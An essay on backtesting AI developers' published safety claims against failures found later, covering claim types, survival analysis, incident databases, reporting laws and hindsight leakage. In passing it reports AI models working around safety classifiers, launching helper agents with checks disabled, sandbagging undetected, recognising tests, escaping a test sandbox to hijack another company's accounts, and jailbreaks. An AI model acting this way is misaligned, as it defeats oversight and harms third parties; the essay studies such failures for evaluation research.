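# Backtesting AI safety claims against failures discovered later

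## What a safety claim predicts and why one would check it later

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests the model and publishes statements about what the model will not do, how rarely it will misbehave, or how well its safeguards hold. A safety claim is a dated statement of this kind, from the developer or an outside evaluator. A failure is a later event or finding that contradicts the claim within the scope its makers gave it. Backtesting safety claims means scoring them, as they stood when they were made, against the failures people have found since, much as an investor tests a trading rule on past prices.

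Backtesting safety claims is meant to show how often developers were right when they said a model was safe enough to release. For a long time there was almost no evidence on this. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observed that evaluators might earn some trust in their forecasts of what models can do by building a good track record, but that no such track records existed. They added that the world might see only a few more generations of models before dangerous ones arrived, which would leave little time to build one.

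### How developers test a model before release

Pre-deployment evaluations are tests that a developer or an outside group runs on a model to judge the risk of releasing it. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems attack the model and adapt their attacks to it. The tests address two broad worries, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses the model to cause harm, for instance by having it write malware. Misalignment is when the model itself acts against what its developers and users want, for instance by deceiving a user about work it has not done.

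Developers guard against misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and by adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block it when it turns dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards and obtains the help they should have refused. Users often find jailbreaks soon after a model's release, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 despite long testing beforehand. Developers report their tests in a system card, a document published with the model, which can run to more than 200 pages.

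Companies and governments base release decisions partly on these test results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considers such testing necessary but insufficient. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that, before release, thieves can steal a model, staff can misuse it, and the model can misbehave inside the company. Even if every claim about the safety of releasing a model proved correct, that would not be evidence about those earlier dangers.

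### Four kinds of claim

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) contains all four kinds of claim. The card describes one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

A **rate** claim gives a frequency. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks and, more rarely still, launching helper agents with the checks switched off. The company reported these cases in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) it monitored. If that rate held, there would be fewer than 1,000 cases in every ten million later completions, which someone could check by counting. But the figure describes past use inside Anthropic, so it predicts later use by outside customers only if they give the model similar work and the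 monitor misses few cases.

An **inability** claim holds that the model cannot do something. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The company held this view "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that model "far from substituting" for the company's own research scientists and engineers. Read literally, an inability claim covers every future user and every prompt and tool they may think of, so failed attempts cannot prove it, but one well-documented success refutes it.

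A **robustness** claim is about how well a model resists attack. When Anthropic launched an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, it announced that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a single item. Anthropic also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and said that complete prevention was probably impossible. A reader may infer that an attacker with similar skill and time will probably fail, but the results don't show what ten times the effort would achieve.

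The wording of such a claim determines what counts against it. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and maintained that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. So in Anthropic's judgement, the June claim still held as worded, even though researchers had bypassed the safeguards within days. In September, Anthropic instead reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Under a scheme the company had proposed in the meantime, severity depends on an attack's breadth, the skill it takes, and how easily others can obtain it. A backtest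 that grouped the June and September claims together would therefore be comparing claims about different kinds of jailbreak.

An **absence** claim reports that testers looked for something and did not see it. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found no instance of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. How well an absence claim predicts later behaviour depends on how likely the testers were to notice the problem. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, a tester who reads 1,000 conversations at random still has a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. According to Transformer,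 Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, because it so often recognised its tests.

Later events cannot falsify an absence claim if it is read strictly, because "We saw no sign of it" remains true after somebody else sees one. To score the claim, one has to turn it into a statement about the world that could prove wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by adding a threshold. Before looking at the outcomes, they preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above roughly 3 cases in 100,000.

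Of the four kinds, only the rate claim comes with a number that can serve as a probability. Developers usually state no probability for inability, robustness and absence claims, though some documents describe likelihood in words. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and several of the supporting claims "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". In the September card, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers can tell that the estimate rose but not by how much, and the usual scoring rules for forecasts need a number. Comparisons are a little better. OpenAI gave no probability when it wrote that Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but later testers can at least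 check the direction.

Many claims are hard to check even on the day they appear. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded 412 claims from evaluation reports and model cards, which are similar to system cards but shorter, and found 26.3% of the safety claims well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Those grades measure the evidence offered, so an unsupported claim may still be true. It can also be unclear which system a claim describes, because developers and hosting companies change the instructions, filters and versions behind a product after launch. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports that an outsider could not use the public documentation of any of 13 providers to trace a published safety evaluation all the way to the system customers were using. A later failure might therefore occur in a system that the claim did not describe.

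### Why good test results may not carry over

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. One reason is that many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut.

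Even a sound benchmark can miss failures that occur in use. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable originals. In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a request might be phrased. In one set of experiments, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around safety training. These cases show that test results can differ from behavior in use and how this can happen, but not how often published safety claims have failed for this reason.

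A rate claim based on test prompts may not show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Developers choose many test prompts because they are difficult or because earlier models failed on them, as Williams and colleagues note. This helps to find weaknesses, but a model that fails on 5% of such prompts might fail in one ordinary chat in 1,000 or one in a million, and we can't work out which from the 5% alone.

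In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) object in principle to inability claims, arguing that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but never upper bounds. When a model fails a task, the evaluators have learned only that they did not get it to succeed with the tools and time they had. The paper's main example is a test of whether GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. In the original benchmark, the model exploited 5% of them. A later project did not retrain the model but gave it better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

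An inability claim therefore depends on assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm and drawn out the model's full ability. They must also have chosen proxy tasks, safer stand-ins for the dangerous activity, that any model capable of the real activity would pass. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be feasible for misuse, where evaluators need only do better than the attackers. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, as long as nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the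 companies often report strong results on dangerous tasks without explaining why those results indicate safety, and that they do too little to draw out what their models can do.

The lower-bound argument is logically valid, and the buffer-overflow case shows that the error can be enormous, but the argument doesn't establish how large the error usually is. Evaluators who cannot prove an upper bound may still guess it well nine times out of ten, or only half the time. Comparing their guesses with what happened would show how often.

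### Predicting one test from another

In 2024, Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposed a way to make that comparison before a model reaches the public. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes "prediction evaluations", in which someone, such as the developer's own testing team, receives the results of an initial set of tests and predicts the results of a different set without running it. A judge then grades the predictions. Chan reasons that people who cannot predict how their model will do on further tests probably cannot predict how it will behave in the world either.

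His worked example imagines a regulator that must approve high-risk models:

1. The developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator builds new tests of the same category of task, with a wider variety of inputs.
2. The regulator places the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run the new tests.
3. The regulator describes the new tests in detail.
4. For each test it asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
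5. The developer hands over its answers.
6. The regulator compares them with what the model actually does.

A developer whose predictions score close to 50%, no better than flipping a coin, has shown a poor grasp of its own model. The regulator might then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve. Beating a coin can be easy, though. If the model fails nine tests in ten, answering "no" every time scores 90%. Chan also suggests a tougher comparison, with a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. He would treat underestimating a dangerous capability as a worse error than overestimating it, because it harms society more. But punishing only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate, so he proposes grading the reasoning behind a prediction as well, or penalising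 developers who repeatedly overestimate.

Chan is unsure whether grading developers on how well they predict test results is worthwhile. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them, and if the results were good, it might be justified in going ahead even if some had surprised it. Perhaps nobody can predict test results much better than anyone else, in which case grading individual developers would reveal little. Chan also doesn't know how feasible it is to predict a model's behaviour without running it. The method is limited because it only checks predictions against test results, so a developer could predict them all correctly and still be surprised by what millions of users do.

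### Checking claims against events

A safety claim can be checked against real use only after that use has happened, and the value of the check depends on when somebody fixed the prediction. A forecast made before release is the cleanest test because the outcomes do not exist yet, but it is slow. A backtest can start today from old system cards because the outcomes are already known. However, the person who decides what an old sentence meant, and which later events count against it, usually knows what happened.

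An outcome-blinded prediction falls between the two because researchers fix it before they see the outcomes, but possibly after those outcomes have occurred. Williams and colleagues estimated how often OpenAI's models would misbehave by having the models answer real past conversations. They call their work on three earlier releases retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they froze their predictions before inspecting the measurements from real traffic, but those predictions relied on a change they had made to the method after the model's release. Blinding stopped them from adjusting the predictions to fit the measurements, though what they learned from the released model could still have influenced the method.

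## How to match past claims with later failures

A backtest starts from the claims and works forward to the failures, even though failures are easier to find. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, for a different purpose. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm, then checked whether the companies involved had warned investors about that kind of harm in their US securities filings. They had filings from both before and after the event for 1,901 incidents, and in 45% of these a company had given the warning beforehand.

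That figure is the share of harms that companies had warned about. It does not measure the share of warnings or reassurances that turned out to be right, because the sample contains only companies with at least one recorded incident. A track record also has to include companies that called their products safe and then had no incidents.

### Collecting the claims

The backtester first picks a period and a set of developers, such as 2025 and five named companies, and gathers every system card, risk report and launch announcement for the models those companies released that year. A list of claims made from memory would contain too many failures, because some claims are famous only because they failed. A mechanical rule for extracting claims also helps. For example, Allmendinger and colleagues took every sentence that named AI or an AI technique in the risk sections of annual and quarterly filings,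 along with the sentences on either side. This gave them 7,495 passages, of which 2,367 disclosed a type of AI risk.

Next, the backtester saves each claim as worded on its date, since companies revise their documents. A later correction counts as a new claim with its own date. The backtester also records the claim's scope: the model version, the safeguards in place, who could use the model, and what tools it had. Engineers face the same task with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a product such as a drone or medical device is safe. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for anything that challenges such an argument. The record includes the system version, the event that revealed the problem, how people found it, and the operating conditions in which the challenge applies. The paper cites the computer scientist John Rushby's point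 that a challenge without a defined scope is not falsifiable, which is also true of a safety claim.

Most claims need some rewriting before anyone can score them. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. A backtester might enter this as "no outsider with ordinary access will document a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, with its launch safeguards, by 9 June 2027". Anthropic did not specify a deadline or the kind of access, so the entry should mark both as the backtester's additions.

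### Defining and finding failures

The backtester sets the follow-up window and defines a failure before searching. A long window catches more failures, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful template for the definition: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is who or what is at risk, O is what exposes them to the harm, R is the event to count, and T is the period. In the paper's example, S is conversations between US users and chatbots, and O is that the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. R is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and T is a calendar year. To fill in the blanks, the backtester has to decide, for instance, whether a failed attempt counts.

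The result can depend heavily on how broadly a match is defined. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to filings using 24 types of risk, and found that for 50% of incidents, the company had not disclosed the relevant type either before or after the incident. The figure fell to 42% with seven broader categories, and to 26% when they counted disclosure of any AI harm as a match. A backtester who chose the definition after seeing the results could make the same developers look careful or careless.

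Backtesters should search equally hard for failures of every claim, using the same databases, search terms, time budget and cut-off date, even where nobody suspects a failure. AI models now make this practical. Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label every incident using a codebook they had written in advance, while a smaller model independently labelled a 10% sample. On 100 incidents, Opus 5.5 and a human coder reached an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even with equal searching, a model with 100 million users has many more people to find its flaws than one with 10,000, so backtesters should also record how widely people used each model.

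### Three dates for one failure

A backtest can date a failure by when the weakness arose, when someone first exploited it, or when it was discovered. Suppose a developer claims on 1 March that its safeguards will keep criminals out for six months. The weakness already exists that day, a criminal first exploits it on 10 August, and a researcher finds the evidence on 20 November. The claim passes if the backtest uses the discovery date, because nothing had come to light by 1 September, but fails if it uses the date of first exploitation. A claim that the safeguards contained no such weakness would have been false on the day it was made.

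A failure can become public months after it happens. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had done this during an internal test, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May. A backtest that closed at the end of August would have missed the events in May. A company may also know of a problem long before the public does. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May.

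Which date to use for a failure depends on the question. The date the weakness arose is the right one for judging whether a claim was true when the developer made it. But many jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that were there at release, so this date would put those failures on day one and couldn't be used to measure how long users were safe in practice. The date of first exploitation is better for that, but often nobody knows it. The discovery date is usually the easiest to establish, but it depends on how hard people looked as well as on how strong the safeguards were. A sensible compromise is to record all three dates where possible, count failures first exploited within the window, and keep searching for some months after the window closes.

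Allmendinger and colleagues could establish when the harm began for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents. For the other 865, they used the date under which a database listed the incident. Their results held with either kind of date, but they compared incidents with company filings, where warnings change slowly. Developers may replace an AI model within months, so an error of a few weeks could more easily change the verdict on a claim about it.

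### Why recent claims look better

Last month's claims usually have a better record than claims from two years ago, because people have had less time to prove them wrong. The table gives invented results for 80 claims of three ages, all with the same cut-off date.

| Age of claims at cut-off | Number of claims | Failed in months 1–6 | Failed in months 7–12 | Failed in months 13–18 | Failed so far |
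|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 20 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 (55%) |
| 12 months | 20 | 4 | 4 | not yet known | 8 (40%) |
| 6 months | 40 | 8 | not yet known | not yet known | 8 (20%) |
| All | 80 | 16 of 80 | 8 of 32 | 3 of 12 | 27 (34%) |

Claims of every age failed at the same rate, 20%, in their first six months. The difference in the last column, where 55% of the oldest claims failed but only 20% of the newest, is therefore not good evidence that developers have improved. The overall figure of 34% is also misleading because it counts the newest claims as successes if they haven't failed yet, when most of their failures may still be to come.

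Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can correct for the fact that some claims have had more time to fail than others. It counts each claim only for as long as someone could have seen it fail. Statisticians call a claim "censored" if it has not failed by the cut-off, because they know only that it lasted at least that long.

The calculation goes period by period. All 80 claims were under observation in months 1–6, and 16 failed, so 80% survived. Of the claims old enough to observe in months 7–12, 32 had survived the first period. Eight of those failed, so 75% survived. In months 13–18, 3 of the remaining 12 failed, and again 75% survived. The estimated share of claims that survive all 18 months is

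0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45,

so about 55% fail within 18 months, compared with 34% in the simple count. The widely used Kaplan–Meier method does the same calculation at the exact time of each failure instead of in six-month blocks.

In this example, the survival estimate equals the failure rate of the oldest group. With real data the two would usually differ, and the survival estimate would be steadier because it also uses early-month data from the newer claims. The estimate remains uncertain for the later months. One more failure among the last 12 claims would have raised it from 55% to 60%.

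The method assumes that the claims that drop out of observation are no more or less likely to fail than those that remain. This can be wrong in several ways:

- Safeguards may have improved, so that newer claims are truly better. The backtester should then calculate a separate curve for each year's claims and compare them at the same age.
- A developer may withdraw a model because it suspects a weakness. The claim then leaves the data just as it was about to fail, and the estimate comes out too favourable.
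- Discovery takes time, so the last few months before the cut-off look too clean. It helps to end the follow-up some months before the date of the search.

Calendar time is a crude measure of how many opportunities a claim had to fail. Where developers publish usage figures, the backtester can count conversations instead of months.

A claim that has stood for six months already provides six months of evidence, even if its full follow-up period has not ended. Leaving out every such claim would be simpler, but would discard most of the evidence on current models. Allmendinger and colleagues excluded 52 incidents because the companies had made no further filing by the end of September 2026. They had little choice, since they wanted to know what the next filing contained.

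### Claims that are hard to score

Many claims are too vague to be proven wrong. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%, and the wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. More specific wording can still lead to disputes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, February 2026). OpenAI disputed this.

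People who do not know the outcome can write down a strict and a lenient reading of each vague claim, so that the backtest can score both. If no outcome could contradict even the strict reading, the claim is unscorable, and the backtest should report how many such claims each developer made. Otherwise a developer could get a perfect record by never writing anything definite. Similarly, when experts' plausible estimates of a harm in incident data span more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate and treat that as a finding.

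If a claim is about one version of a model, the backtester should stop counting failures against it when the developer changes that version, for instance by replacing its filters. If the claim is about a product whose users don't choose the version, it makes more sense to keep counting after changes. Stopping at each change would leave hardly any follow-up time for a product that its developer updates every week. Outsiders often cannot see the changes, so some claims will need scoring both ways.

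A failure contradicts a claim only if it happened under the conditions the claim covers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products, and one of the models was unreleased. The breach would therefore contradict a claim that the sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, would contain the models during testing, but not a claim that the public product, with its safeguards on, will refuse to hack other companies. A backtest should list the failures that fell outside the scope of the claims. If most of the serious failures are on that list, the claims may be accurate but of little use for judging the overall risk.

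**Warnings that lead to a fix.** Suppose an evaluator warns that attackers will get past a filter within a month, the developer repairs the filter, and no attack succeeds. Scoring the warning as a false alarm would penalise the evaluator for being useful, but scoring it as correct would let evaluators take credit for preventing attacks that might never have happened. The evaluator predicted an attack on the unrepaired filter, so if the developer kept a copy, someone can test the prediction directly. It may also help to look at other companies that left the same weakness unrepaired. If neither is possible, the backtester should end the observation period on the day of the repair and record the outcome as unknown. This rule applies only to the weakness that the developer repaired because, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, a fix addresses one failure of one system, while the same type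 of risk may remain in the company's other systems.

Repairs can make safety claims look more accurate than they were. A developer might announce that its safeguards are strong, learn of a hole from a researcher a week later, and close it before anyone exploits it. No users were harmed, but the developer's pre-release tests still missed the hole. If the backtest is meant to measure how good those tests are, the hole should count as a failure.

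### Scoring conditional claims

A developer might object that its safety claims should not be scored as forecasts, because they are conditional and give reasons for a decision rather than predict what will happen. Gohar and colleagues give the example of the claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, which someone might challenge by adding "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". If wind shear then brings the drone down, it crashed in conditions the engineers did not have in mind. Similarly, a developer may judge that a model is safe to release given its monitoring, its access rules and the tools attackers have today. Barnett and Thiergart likewise point out that inability claims rest on assumptions.

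It would be unfair to count a failure against a claim whose conditions did not hold, but the backtester can still score the claim in cases where they did hold, and can score the conditions separately. A developer that releases a model because it is safe "as long as nobody steals it" is also predicting that nobody will steal it. If someone does, the conditional claim may still be true, but the developer was wrong about something its decision depended on. Both predictions matter to anyone deciding how far to trust the next release.

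The objection does hold for claims whose conditions are so numerous or so loose that no failure could fall within them. Those claims belong with the unscorable ones.

### Where records of failures come from

Most public records of AI failures come from the news. The AI Incident Database, which edits and publishes reports submitted by volunteers, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, groups news reports automatically and has a much higher count, which reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD figure includes hazards (potential dangers) as well as actual harm. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*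 (2025) warns that counts for past years also change as editors add old cases, so a backtester should save a dated copy of any database.

Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of AI incidents combines how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. It also depends on what counts as one incident. The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database between 2024 and 2025 therefore does not show that AI became 55% more dangerous. When they searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But a single entry can cover a great many cases, and they estimated that the 2024 entries covered two cases of harm and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 entries described safety tests in which researchers had obtained harmful answers,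 rather than harm to users.

News coverage favours sudden and dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone reports. Quiet misbehaviour is also easy to miss. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on the social network X that reported AI systems scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals their users did not want. It points out that many users would not recognise such behaviour, and that confidentiality rules may prevent professional developers from sharing the evidence.

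AI companies publish reports on misuse they have detected. These can describe events that no journalist could have found, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that the numbers depend on how much a company invests in detection and include harms it prevented. A company that doubles its monitoring staff may report more misuse even though its product is no worse. Ranking developers by these reports could therefore penalize those that monitor most closely. Companies disclose much less in their securities filings, where Allmendinger and colleagues found that they had themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

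Researchers also disclose flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish a flaw, which is a condition of the system, from an incident, which is an event that caused or could have caused harm. A well-documented flaw is enough to show that a robustness or inability claim failed. A good disclosure also gives the model version and the method of attack, which news stories often leave out. A disclosure is less useful for checking a rate claim because it does not show how often ordinary users will encounter the flaw. Such reports are also unevenly available. Wei and Heim note that some developers give users and the public no way to report harm, and that existing forms do not always record what happened.

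### What the law requires companies to report

Reporting duties could fill some of these gaps, but so far they have given outside researchers little. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

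In the Hugging Face breach, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company. A state emergency official testified at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, so the developer had no duty under that law to tell the state. Even when companies do report, the public may learn little. Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The text of the law published by Counsel Stack also provides for Cal OES to send a report to the Legislature and the Governor.

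In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and say that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November 2026, the state released recommendations to expand incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but they are not yet law. New York's reporting duty starts in 2027. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same terms as California's, so they would probably leave out the same kinds of event.

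The EU's AI Act covers more companies. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and companies that provide or deploy "high-risk" systems to report them to national authorities. Amendments in July 2026 gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising AI systems and receiving incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But they also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for one major list of uses and to 2028 for others, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025, but it had not issued final guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation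 Timeline* appeared in 2026. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and that its definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

### How under-reporting flatters claims

A backtest scores a false claim as a success if nobody reports the failure that disproves it. Suppose each false claim leads to exactly one failure, and a backtest finds that 20% of claims failed. The true figure is about 22% if people report 91% of failures, but 80% if they report only a quarter. Wei and Heim cite 91% as an estimate of the share of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft that people report to the US aviation regulator. AI has no comparable estimate, so a backtester should write "no known failure" instead of "no failure".

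Under-reporting affects inability claims and rate claims differently. A single documented success refutes an inability claim. If 20 users each achieve one and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is an 88% chance of at least one report. If only one user succeeds, the chance is 10%. Backtests of inability claims will therefore tend to catch common failures and miss rare ones, including potentially catastrophic ones. For a rate claim, every missing report lowers the measured failure rate, so if people report one failure in ten, the measured rate is a tenth of the true rate.

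Comparing two databases can give a rough estimate of how many failures both miss. Suppose one lists 60 failures, the other lists 40, and 20 appear in both. The second database contains a third of the failures in the first, so if the two collect their cases independently, it probably contains about a third of all failures, which implies a total of 120. Together the databases list 80, so about 40 are missing from both. But AI incident databases draw on much of the same news coverage, so they overlap more than independent ones would, and this method would underestimate the number missing. For failures that never reach the news, outsiders need the developers' own monitoring data. *Scheming in the wild* concludes that without such data, it is impossible to determine how much higher the true rate of scheming is than public reports suggest.

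## How knowledge of the outcome spoils a backtest

A backtester has to decide which published safety claims to include, what each one meant, how probable a failure seemed at the time, and which events count against it. Leakage occurs when information from after the claim's date influences any of these decisions. It can make a prediction look better than it was, or make a developer look careless for missing something nobody could have foreseen. People who have learned an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it was, according to research going back to 1975 cited in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026).

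Researchers have mostly studied leakage in AI systems that forecast general events, such as elections, missile tests and share prices, rather than in backtests of safety claims. They give a model a past date, ask it about events whose outcomes are now known, and grade its answers. Later information can leak into a safety backtest in much the same ways, though the size of the effect may differ.

### Choosing claims and questions after the event

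The simplest kind of leakage is picking claims because they failed. Suppose developers made 200 claims and 20 of them failed. A backtester working from memory might recall 15 of the failures and 15 of the 180 claims that held. The failure rate in this sample would be 50%, compared with 10% across all 200 claims.

Selection can also hide failures. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that news coverage of a company soon stops after it shuts down, so question sets built from news stories rarely include questions about its later revenue. Claims about an AI model that its developer withdrew after a few weeks could be left out in the same way.

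The date of a backtest can give away answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can grade a prediction only if the answer is already known, and in 2035 the only answer anyone could know is "yes". One published set of questions, all with outcomes known by January 2024, included whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of that set had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In another set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason.

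A safety backtest run in 2026 would have this problem if it asked whether anyone would find a universal jailbreak of some model by 2028, and kept the question only if someone had already found one. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which an evaluator could already verify every possible answer, but for safety claims, survival analysis would discard less data.

Questions written after an event also tend to describe it too exactly. Some researchers have used AI models to turn news stories into questions meant to read as if they were written beforehand. One set included the question of whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened, so "yes" is a safe guess. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this set and gave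 it no news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

A backtester who knows about the Hugging Face breach could make a similar mistake by asking whether OpenAI had ruled out an agent hijacking accounts on a model-sharing site. A fairer backtest would start from what the company claimed, for instance about whether its test environments would contain its models.

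### Search tools that return later text

Backtesters often need to know what was public on the day of a claim, but the obvious method, a web search with a date filter, can let in later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set each search engine to exclude anything published after the question opened, then had an AI judge read the roughly 73,000 pages returned. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cut-off. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

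Later text gets past the filters in several ways. Publishers update old pages, as with a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. The only later text in one 2016 article was a box of related stories, which included one about a missile launch in December 2023. Some pages have the wrong date. A page can also reveal an answer by leaving something out, like a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that mentions no war. A timeline of a company's security incidents could reveal the outcome of a safety claim in the same way.

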